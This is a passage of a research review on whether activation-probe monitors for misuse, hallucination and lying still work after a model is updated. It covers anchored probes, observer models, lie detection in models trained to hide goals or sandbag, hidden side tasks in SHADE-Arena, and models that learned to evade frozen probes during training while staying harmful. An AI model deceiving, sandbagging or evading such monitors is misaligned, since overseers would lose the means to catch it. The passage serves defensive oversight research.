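But the same researchers found that texts that are close together in one model are somewhat more likely to be close together in another, even though the coordinates differ. For each of 5,000 questions with answers, they listed the ten others with the most similar activations in each model. The lists from two models overlapped by 3% to 11%, compared with 0.2% expected by chance.

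### Anchored probes

An anchored probe uses these similarities in place of coordinates. Bakker and Louizos choose k texts from the training data as anchors (300 for trivia and mathematics, 600 for safety) and describe every other text by its distance from each anchor. For a text x, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x). They then compute its angle to the vector of each anchor a_i:

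r_i(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_i) / (|g(x)| × |g(a_i)|) ), for i = 1, …, k.

The probe's inputs are these k angles. Every model yields the same number of angles in the same order, whatever its width, and the operator doesn't have to match layers between models. To move the probe, the operator runs the anchors through the new model once, without labels.

Suppose a model places two anchors, a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for a bread recipe, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new text at (0.87, 0.5) is 30° from the first and 60° from the second. A probe that weights these angles by −1 and 1 gives the text a score of −30 + 60 = 30. A second model with three coordinates might place the anchors at (0, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0) and the text at (0, 1, 1.73). The angles are again 30° and 60°, so the score is still 30.

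This works because rotating all the activations, or enlarging them all by the same factor, leaves the angles unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes the angles, as does adding a constant to every activation. If the second model's third coordinate were twice as large, the angles would be 16° and 74° and the score would be 58. The probe might still rank texts correctly, but its old threshold would be wrong.

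Bakker and Louizos tested the method on three kinds of task. In the trivia tasks, the probe read the model just before it answered a multiple-choice question and predicted either the option the model would choose or the correct one. In the safety task, the probe read the model's answers to prompts from two public collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and predicted whether a separate safety classifier would label them unsafe. In the mathematics task, the probe read the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicted whether the final answer would be right.

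The researchers treated each model in turn as the new one and applied the probe that had worked best among the remaining models, unchanged. The last column of the table shows how much of the AUROC above 0.5 this probe kept, compared with an anchored probe trained on the new model.

| Task | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe, moved | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
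| Correct trivia answer | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct mathematical solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The model's own choice of trivia answer was easier still, and moved probes kept 99%. They kept an average of 85% on the two safety collections, the lowest for any kind of task. The BeaverTails result is also very uncertain, because a test set of 200 answers contained only about 4 to 24 unsafe ones (2% to 12%, depending on the model).

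Moving the probe reduces performance more at low false-positive rates. At a 10% false-positive rate, recall fell from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat. These figures assume a threshold that gives exactly 10% on the new model, and the operator can't find that threshold without known benign cases from that model.

Anchoring also helped when the model kept its architecture. The small refusal adapters lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by up to 0.10, but lowered that of anchored probes by at most about 0.04.

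### From a small model to a large one

Bakker and Louizos report a result that looks especially useful for a lab about to release a bigger model. They trained anchored probes on three sizes of Llama to identify the correct answer to two-option questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and moved each probe to the other two sizes.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on the 1B model | AUROC on the 8B model | AUROC on the 70B model |
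|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe did almost as well on the 70B model as the 70B model's own probe, and far better than on the 1B model. Probes moved from larger models to smaller ones performed close to chance. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's probe relies on features that larger models also have, while the larger models' probes rely on finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

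A simpler explanation may be that the probes detect only which answer the model is about to choose. They read the position where the model is about to write its answer, and the choice is easy to detect there in any of these models. Such a probe would do well on a model that usually answers correctly and near chance on one that guesses. The trivia results fit this, because moved probes did better the more accurate the new model was, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over 36 combinations of model and dataset. If so, the 0.948 is weak evidence about a misuse monitor, which has to detect something other than the model's next word.

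### Moves that failed

The researchers also tested three models from families that had played no part in choosing the probes. Trivia probes still worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94 for the correct answer. The other results varied much more. In each cell below, the first number is for the moved probe and the second is for an anchored probe trained on the new model.

| New model | Toxic-chat | BeaverTails | Mathematics |
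|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.876 / 0.896 | 0.792 / 0.951 | Not an outside model for this task |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.726 / 0.869 | 0.630 / 0.856 | Not an outside model for this task |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.669 / 0.731 | 0.575 / 0.852 | 0.524 / 0.787 |

The clearest failure was in mathematics on GPT-OSS-20B, where the moved probe was barely better than guessing. A new probe reached 0.787, so the model's activations did contain information about whether its solution would be correct. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. That may have caused the failure, but the model differs from the others in too many ways to be sure. The architecture doesn't always prevent a probe from being moved, since trivia probes were moved to GPT-OSS-20B successfully.

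A probe may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.83, while one moved in the opposite direction scored 0.43. Transfer is worse when the data changes along with the model. Probes trained on BeaverTails scored only 0.65 on Toxic-chat with a different model.

Bakker and Louizos found no reliable label-free warning sign that a moved probe would fail. Agreement between two models' distances between anchors was only weakly related to how well a probe moved between them, and CKA was no better. An operator therefore needs labelled cases from the new model to test a moved probe, and could use some of them to train a new one. Moved probes are most attractive where labelled cases are unavailable, for instance when a customer runs a model on private data that the monitor's developer can't see.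 They could also serve as a stopgap while a lab labels the new model's answers.

Some failures come from the stored means and standard deviations, which are easy to replace. A small neural network used instead of a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.63 on Toxic-chat after being moved. Standardising the angles with the new model's own anchors raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.78, again without labels. The same change made little difference to linear probes.

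### Learning what models share

Anchored probes use a fixed formula, whereas CHORD, Deng and colleagues' proposed system for detecting hallucinations, learns which relations carry over between models. It spreads each model's coordinates over a vector of a common width, fills the gaps with zeros, and cuts the vector into blocks. For every pair of blocks from selected tokens and layers, it records how similar their contents are and how far apart they lie in the text, in layer depth and within the vector. A neural network learns which patterns of these relations accompany hallucinated answers. At each step, training holds out one source model and favours changes that also improve detection on that model.

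CHORD was trained on two model families at a time and tested on a third. On six Llama and Qwen models, it reached an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for the best method that needs no training, which queries the model repeatedly. Much of this advantage comes from setting source models aside. Without that step, CHORD's lead on the three Llama models shrank from about 0.09 to between 0.01 and 0.03. A lab that wants a detector for future models therefore needs labelled answers from several existing models, and has to train the detector specifically to cope with a change of model.

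### Learned adapters

Another approach is to train an adapter that translates each new model's activations for a shared detector. Bakker and Louizos describe ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector from 2025, as the closest earlier system to their own. ACT-ViT passes each model's activations through a linear adapter specific to that model, then through a vision transformer (a type of network designed for images) shared by all the models. Its developers trained the shared part on labelled activations from several models and datasets. For a new model, they train only a new adapter.

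A linear adapter is a matrix that multiplies the activations. Provided the new model has not lost the information, the adapter can reverse a swap of two coordinates, a rotation or an uneven stretch, all of which would make an anchored probe inaccurate. However, a full matrix from 8,192 coordinates to 4,096 has 33.6 million entries to estimate, so fitting it requires many examples or strong restrictions on the matrix.

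Those examples don't need labels if the lab still has the old model. The lab can run the same texts through both models and fit the matrix to predict the old activations from the new ones, which is realignment across architectures. Other researchers have fitted similar mappings to apply a change made to one model's activations in another model. In both cases, someone must fit and test a new component for every new model, whereas an anchored probe only requires running the new model on the anchors.

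### Leaving the monitor on another model

In the third approach, the operator keeps one model, the observer, frozen with its probe and feeds it whatever text the production model writes. Replacing the production model then changes the observer's input but not the coordinates of its internal states, so the probe doesn't have to be moved. Obeso and colleagues had already done something similar when they reused one model's labelled answers on other models.

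Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (*Grounding Probes*, 2026) built a detector of this kind for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The observer reads the documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating text. A linear probe on its middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer, estimates whether any part of the answer lacks support in the documents. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 human-annotated answers and tested it on 2,700 others generated by six models.

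With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave only 0.42 to 0.73, so their activations held information that their replies did not. Leaving one generating model out of training lowered AUROC on that model's answers by about 0.02, a much smaller drop than in most of the moves between models described above, although the tasks differ.

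An observer must still receive text in the template used in training and run in the same number format as in training. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally mismatched the format during development, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The observer also needs an extra pass, which takes from 60 milliseconds per answer for the smallest observer to 198 for the largest, whereas a probe on the generating model reads activations that already exist.

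A frozen observer also does not guarantee a stable operating point. About 35% of the test answers contained unsupported claims. At the default threshold, the probes had an F1 of 0.74 to 0.76, where F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On the two generating models with unsupported claims in only about 10% of answers, F1 was 0.40. Rarer errors alone lower F1, but the probes' probabilities were also less well calibrated when the rate was not near 35%. This problem is known in medicine as case mix, and a lab could cause it by switching to a more accurate production model.

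The observer's ability also matters. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) trained a linear probe together with a few vectors inserted into a frozen model's input. It trained one such detector on each of several models, using that model's own answers to trivia questions, and then tested it on the other models' answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. Yet for a given set of answers, the best detector was usually the one on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, whichever model had written them. Detectors on smaller models did worse on stronger models' answers, so an observer that is adequate today may become inadequate as production models improve.

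An observer can't read the state of the model that wrote the text. This matters a great deal for detecting lies, but little for a misuse monitor or for checking an answer against documents, where the text contains the evidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) studied fine-tuned versions of one model that pursue different hidden goals. Two versions denied having the same goal, and the denial was true for one and a lie for the other. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, but a probe on the models' own activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. An observer would have received practically the same words in both cases and could not have told them apart.

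### Better probes on larger models

A lab can also train a new probe instead of moving the old one. New probes tend to perform better on larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on nine models, using 163,016 transcripts, half of which ended with a reply that contradicted something established earlier. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, also a hidden side task. The probes had to flag the agent's steps from the point where it began the side task.

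At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 14% of these steps on Qwen3.5-2B and 75% on the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall did not improve further with size, at 75% for 122 billion parameters and 73% for 397 billion. In the Nemotron-3 family, recall rose from 23% on the smallest model to 39% and 46% on the larger ones. Each model generated its own runs, so part of the difference may come from what the agents did rather than from how easily a probe can read their activations. The researchers also set each threshold on the test steps, so recall in live use could be lower.

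None of this shows that an old probe would work on a larger model, because every probe in the comparison was trained on activations from the model it monitored. A refit probe that performs well shows only that the information is present, not that it is still where the old weights read it. In the mathematics results on GPT-OSS-20B, the information was present but no longer where the old weights read it.

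The material for building probes did carry over. The labels in this collection depend only on each transcript's content, so Hollinsworth and colleagues could use the same transcripts for all nine models. They chose their training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, then repeated the search on two other large models, for four kinds of probe on each. The original settings were the best or second best in seven of the eight cases.

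The best probe design differed between models. On the largest Nemotron-3 model, a simple average of linear probes from six layers caught 46% of side-task steps, while the more complex designs caught 29% to 39%. On Kimi K3, the same simple probe caught 16%, and the best of the more complex designs caught 65%. A lab that refits its old design on a new model and gets a poor result should try other designs before concluding that the information is missing from the model's internal state.

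## Does the monitor still measure lying or hallucination after retraining?

Refitting a probe on the updated model can still produce a bad monitor if the labels are out of date. Retraining can change which questions a model answers wrongly, what it treats as true and when it lies. A "hallucination" or "lie" label that was right for the old model may therefore be wrong for the new one, even for the same question.

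### Old labels on a new model

Suppose a lab tests a hallucination monitor on 1,000 factual questions, and the old model answered 300 of them wrongly. An update corrects 150 of those answers but breaks 30 that used to be right, so the new model gets 180 wrong. A perfect detector would flag exactly those 180. If the lab scores it against the old labels, it gets this table:

| | Old label "wrong" | Old label "right" |
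|---|---|---|
| Flagged (the new model is wrong) | 150 | 30 |
| Not flagged (the new model is right) | 150 | 670 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

The perfect detector appears to have a recall of 150/300 = 50% and a false-positive rate of 30/700 = 4.3%. If it scores flagged answers 1 and all others 0, its AUROC appears to be 0.73, so the lab might well discard it.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A monitor that kept flagging the same 300 questions would score perfectly against the old labels, but it would miss 30 of the 180 real errors and flag 150 of the correct answers (18%).

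Even with correct labels, a problem remains because the update has also changed the mix of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers, both before and after the update. The share of its flags that are right still falls from 87% to 78% because the updated model makes fewer errors.

Labels attached to a piece of text stay valid longer, because a made-up citation is still made up when another model processes it. But stored answers can't show how often the updated model invents citations, or whether the probe detects it when that happens.

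### A false statement is not yet a lie

Lies are harder to label, because a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. The training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. The text is the same in all three cases. A deception probe should not flag a sincere error, but a lab that labels every false sentence a lie will count this as a miss.

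In their work on the FIBS transcripts, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

- **Context.** The transcript contains clear evidence for a fact, such as a tool result, and the answer contradicts it.
- **Neutral questioning.** The model gives one answer under pressure and reliably gives the opposite answer when the researchers remove the pressure.
- **Training.** The model has learned to predict a body of text that it could predict well only by treating the statement as true.

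A contradiction within a transcript is still a contradiction after an update, provided that the updated model can follow the text. But the model's answers to neutral questions may change, and further training may overwrite a belief that earlier training put there. The table below is a proposal based on these definitions.

| Label | What settles it | Reusable after an update? |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants help with a weapon | The request | Yes |
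| The answer cites a paper that doesn't exist | The answer and the outside world | Yes, for that answer |
| The model gets this question wrong | The model's current answer | No |
| The answer contradicts a tool result | The transcript | Yes |
| The answer contradicts the model's belief | The model's answers in other settings | No |

A model's belief can also depend on the setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny this goal. With free users, it behaved like the original model. At a 2% false-positive rate, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, a lab that suspects a lie has to establish what the model believed in that same setting.

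### Verifying beliefs in models trained to lie

Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so they built 13 of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some assume the user is female, or male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions asked in English, or invent citations about AI safety. Each model reasons about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, but denies it in its answer.

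The team discarded every response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. But the training examples contained such reasoning, and the models might only have been reciting it, so the team also tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of such tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new maths problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

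Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the collection contains only lies that someone has a way to detect.

They compared the detectors' results on these models with results on prompted lies, where a system prompt leads the model to answer trivia questions falsely even though it can answer them correctly. Across 31 open-weight models, detectors tended to catch prompted lies better in more capable models. The table gives median results for the Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

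| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that judged the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. This score overstates its ability to detect lies, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

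The team trained each detector afresh for every model, including every trained liar, so outdated weights can't explain the losses. They also gave the original models the same gender secrets through a system prompt, without any fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, so they are evidently poor at detecting this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its loss. The Apollo probe's threshold probably contributed to its poor performance, since its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 despite an AUROC of 0.75, well above chance.

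Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results with probes trained on much more varied examples. They tested the probes on the same seven types of hidden behaviour, plus Bird Labs. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models. A much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well.

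The exception was the maths model, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it underperforms when it denies doing so. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the 94% that Cooney and colleagues measured, unless the belief was activated by the chain of thought, which Hollinsworth and colleagues removed before running the probe. The explanation may be right, but if researchers can question whether the model holds the belief whenever a probe scores badly, no result can count against the probe. A lab should determine what its model believes before it looks at the probe's scores.

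### Instructed lies and spontaneous ones

Most lie detectors are trained on answers from models told to lie, because such examples are easy to collect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. These scores can be misleading, because only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous, meaning given without an added instruction to deceive.

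The team then compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same prompt. The detector gave instructed lies the higher score in 90% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and the training data. It gave spontaneous lies the higher score in only 53% to 72% of pairs. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

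The overall AUROC hid this because spontaneous lies were rare, making up 4.2% of the positives on the larger model. A detector that ranked every instructed lie perfectly and every spontaneous lie at random would still have an AUROC of 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98.

The missed lies were also subtle, and the researchers don't regard the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. In one case, an AI that manages shipments had to tell a religious leader how safe his donations were. Both the truthful answer and the one labelled deceptive disclosed, in nearly the same words, that explosives had passed through undetected. The detector scored the two within 0.01 of each other, and a human might also have rated them about the same.

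*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a smaller gap on Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. The lies may have been more blatant than those in the other study, because the scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive and a language model sorted the answers into honest and deceptive. Both results support training on spontaneous lies where a lab can get them.

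The token position where the probe is applied also matters. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. An instruction to lie is already in the prompt at that point, but a spontaneous lie may leave little trace until the model starts writing it.

### Probes fitted only where the model is honest

A lab with no examples of lying might fit a truth probe to honest answers and hope that it also works when the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this approach with a game in which the model's prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earns rewards for reporting the bit truthfully to an ally and for reporting the opposite to a rival.

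| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the truth and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to ally cases could be detecting either one. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that detects the rewarded answer ranks every case backwards and has an AUROC of 0 as a truth detector.

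On a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to the rival every time, the probe fitted to ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006, meaning its ranking was almost completely reversed. A probe fitted to both ally and rival cases scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that training had erased the truth from the model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. It may also have detected a stored copy of the bit from the prompt, which wouldn't help a monitor assess facts that the prompt doesn't state.

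The same ambiguity can mislead a lab that refits its probe after an update. Jayabahu gave an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and fitted a new probe to the ally cases under each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival cases ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe fitted under another prompt and then frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one of the prompts, the refit and frozen probes both classified new ally cases perfectly, but on rival cases the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. A refit probe can therefore perform perfectly on honest answers and still fail on lies. But freezing isn't always safer. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 on one version of Gemma, while refit probes reached 1.000.

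Role-play causes similar confusion. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half written in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. To establish each model's default beliefs, they asked it every question five times in its ordinary assistant role and dropped the question if its answers didn't match the facts. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

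Several of these probes tracked whether the model was following instructions, or how likely its words were. In one test, the prompt asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, and the choices were a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe passed all three. Its training data included answers that went against instructions, so true answers were no longer always the ones that followed instructions.

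Researchers disagree about whether a model that says something false in character is lying. von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief as a lie, because it can harm a user either way. Cooney and colleagues point out that a role-playing model may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying by their definition. A lab needs to choose one definition and keep it across updates. Otherwise, an update that makes the model role-play more readily could raise or lower the apparent number of lies depending on who labelled the statements.

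### Different kinds of deception

A probe that detects one form of deception may also miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on plain facts that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. They tested the probes on ten collections of deceptive answers from Gemma-2-9B. The standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement pair raised it by 0.032. Choosing the best prompts for each collection raised it by 0.108, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose the prompts after seeing the test scores.

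The wording of the training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation between probes, while the layer explained only 2.7%. In one collection, the model contradicted facts it knew because the user pressured it. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained directly on each collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the signal was nearly always detectable.

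Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same pattern on Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on deceptive role-play, had an AUROC of 0.874 when the model had to say whether it had traded on inside information. The AUROC fell to 0.706 on reports that concealed such a trade and to 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the target cases scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

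An update can weaken a monitor without changing the signal it relies on. If the old model mostly invented facts and the new one mostly leaves things out, a probe trained on inventions will miss more lies. Luikham trained a three-way probe on instructed lies to tell inventions, omissions and honest answers apart. On spontaneous answers, it recognised only 16% of the inventions and 39% of the omissions. A lab that reports one recall figure for "deception" can't tell when a model shifts from one kind of lie to another, so it should report recall for each kind separately.

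### When the monitor has helped train the model

A developer may also use a monitor as a training signal, rewarding the model for activations that the probe scores as honest or harmless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied how this affects the monitor. At each step the model writes answers, and the probe gives each token a score z, where a positive score means harmful or dishonest. The training loss for a token is max(0, 1 + z), so lowering z below −1 doesn't reduce the loss further. Another penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

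When the probe was frozen, the model soon learned to evade it. The probe's loss fell to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. For example, suppose harmful answers have activation (2, 3), harmless ones have (−2, −3), and the probe's score is the first coordinate. Training can move the harmful answers to (−1, 3), so the probe no longer flags them. The second coordinate still separates the two groups, and the answers may be just as harmful.

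Continuously updated probes worked much better than frozen ones. After each step of model training, the researchers trained the probe a little further on the model's new activations, starting from the probe's current weights. Harmful compliance fell substantially. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The main results don't include what the paper calls retrained probes, which the researchers discard and fit from scratch after every step.

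The less harmful models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Instead, one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and others produced garbled text. A lab would have to decide how to label such answers before validating a harmfulness monitor on them.

After training, new linear probes could still detect dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, almost the same as before. This is evidence against the view that developers should never train on interpretability signals because doing so ruins them for monitoring. But the probes' training and test data came from the same collection of instructed lies, so these results don't show that the probes can still detect spontaneous lies.

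Using a monitor less directly can have a similar effect. In a study of preference learning, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used a lie detector only to decide which answers a careful labeller should check. The other answers went to a labeller who preferred convincing lies. Even with the detector set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, after training 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers were deceptive and unflagged at the team's fixed evaluation threshold. For the largest model, the figure was 14%. Refitting the detector on the trained 8B and 70B models barely changed its results. The team could count the lies the detector missed only because a separate language model had judged the answers.

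Once a monitor's scores have influenced training, a low score is weak evidence of good behaviour, because training rewarded low scores. Validation then needs a second monitor that the developer has kept out of the model's training. A reasonable, though not established, rule is that the developer should not use the second monitor's scores in the loss, the preference labels or the choice of which version to release. This monitor should also be trained on different examples, because a new probe fitted to the same data may miss the same cases as the old one. The developer still has to check the model's answers directly, since both monitors could miss the same lies.

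### Collecting new behaviour from the updated model

A lab can use stored transcripts to test whether a probe still works on familiar text, but not to find out what the updated model believes or what new forms of deception it has learned. Tests on stored transcripts may also underestimate the false-alarm rate. When Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained a detector on other models' answers and applied it to the 8B Llama's own answers, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful ones at its most sensitive settings.

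Revalidating a deception monitor therefore requires fresh answers from the updated model. No standard procedure exists, but the studies above suggest one. The lab asks the new model each question several times, giving it no reason to lie, and keeps the questions it answers consistently. The lab then asks those questions again in situations that reward a false answer, without telling the model to lie. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer. Honest answers given under the same pressure serve as the negative cases, so that the monitor can't succeed by detecting pressure alone. People should check a sample of the labels, since Luikham's language-model judge agreed with a human on only 85% of ratings for inventions and 82% for omissions.

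The main obstacle is that spontaneous lies can be rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China politically sensitive questions, sampling 25 answers per question in repeated rounds until they had at least 100 truthful and 100 deceptive answers. The larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer falsehoods. If an updated model lies in 2% of its answers under pressure, a lab needs about 5,000 answers to find 100 lies. If another update halves that rate, the lab needs about 10,000.

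## How can a lab find out why a monitor failed?

A monitor may do worse after an update because the cases are harder or because its weights no longer suit the model it reads. Similarly, a medical risk score may do badly at a new hospital because the patients are different or because the score's weights are wrong. Medical statisticians have methods for telling these two causes apart. No standard procedure exists for monitors, so the sequence of tests proposed below combines the clinical methods with checks from the probe studies.

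### Different patients or wrong weights?

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed comparing a model's AUROC on new patients with benchmark values. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explained how to calculate two of these benchmarks.

The model-based AUROC is what the old model would score on the new patients if all its predicted risks were right. To calculate it, the statistician randomly simulates an outcome for each patient from the predicted probability, computes AUROC from those outcomes, and averages at least 100 repetitions for a stable figure. The refitted AUROC shows how well the same predictors can do once the statistician re-estimates their weights on the new patients. If the observed AUROC has fallen but matches both benchmarks,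 the new patients are harder to tell apart. If it is below both, the weights are wrong.

The earlier example had 800 patients with a predicted risk of 10% and 200 with a predicted risk of 50%. If those risks had been right, AUROC would have been 0.72. It was 0.61 because the model predicted too large a difference in risk between the groups. Refitting would leave it at 0.61, since the model already ranks the two groups correctly.

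Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with one predictor and tested it on two kinds of new patients:

| New patients | AUROC in development | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More alike, predictor equally strong | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| More varied, predictor weaker | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

AUROC fell in the first case although the model was still correct. In the second, the weight was wrong but AUROC stayed the same because greater variety among the patients offset the weaker predictor. An unchanged AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the weights still fit.

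They also took a real model that predicts death after brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in development, and tested it on 14 other datasets. Two of these gave almost the same AUROC for different reasons. On one, the model scored 0.68, close to its benchmarks of 0.69 (model-based) and 0.68 (refitted), so differences in the patients explain the small fall from 0.71. On the other, it scored 0.69 against benchmarks of 0.77 and 0.73. Its old weights gave an AUROC 0.04 lower than refitted ones, and the predictors were also less informative there than the model implied.

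Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) compare two samples of patients directly in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. They fit a membership model, a logistic regression that uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which sample a patient came from. If this model's AUROC is near 0.5, the samples are nearly interchangeable. They also compare the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor in the two samples. Their example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which had an AUROC of 0.79 in the 1,295 primary care patients used to develop it.

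| New sample | AUROC of the membership model | AUROC of the clot model | Calibration-in-the-large | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, first | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Primary care, second | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Secondary care | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The first sample closely resembled the development sample, so it was a weak test of whether the model would work elsewhere. Even so, the predicted risks were too high, because only 16% of these patients had a clot, compared with 22% in development. The other two samples were more varied, and the model ranked patients by risk more accurately in them than in the development sample.

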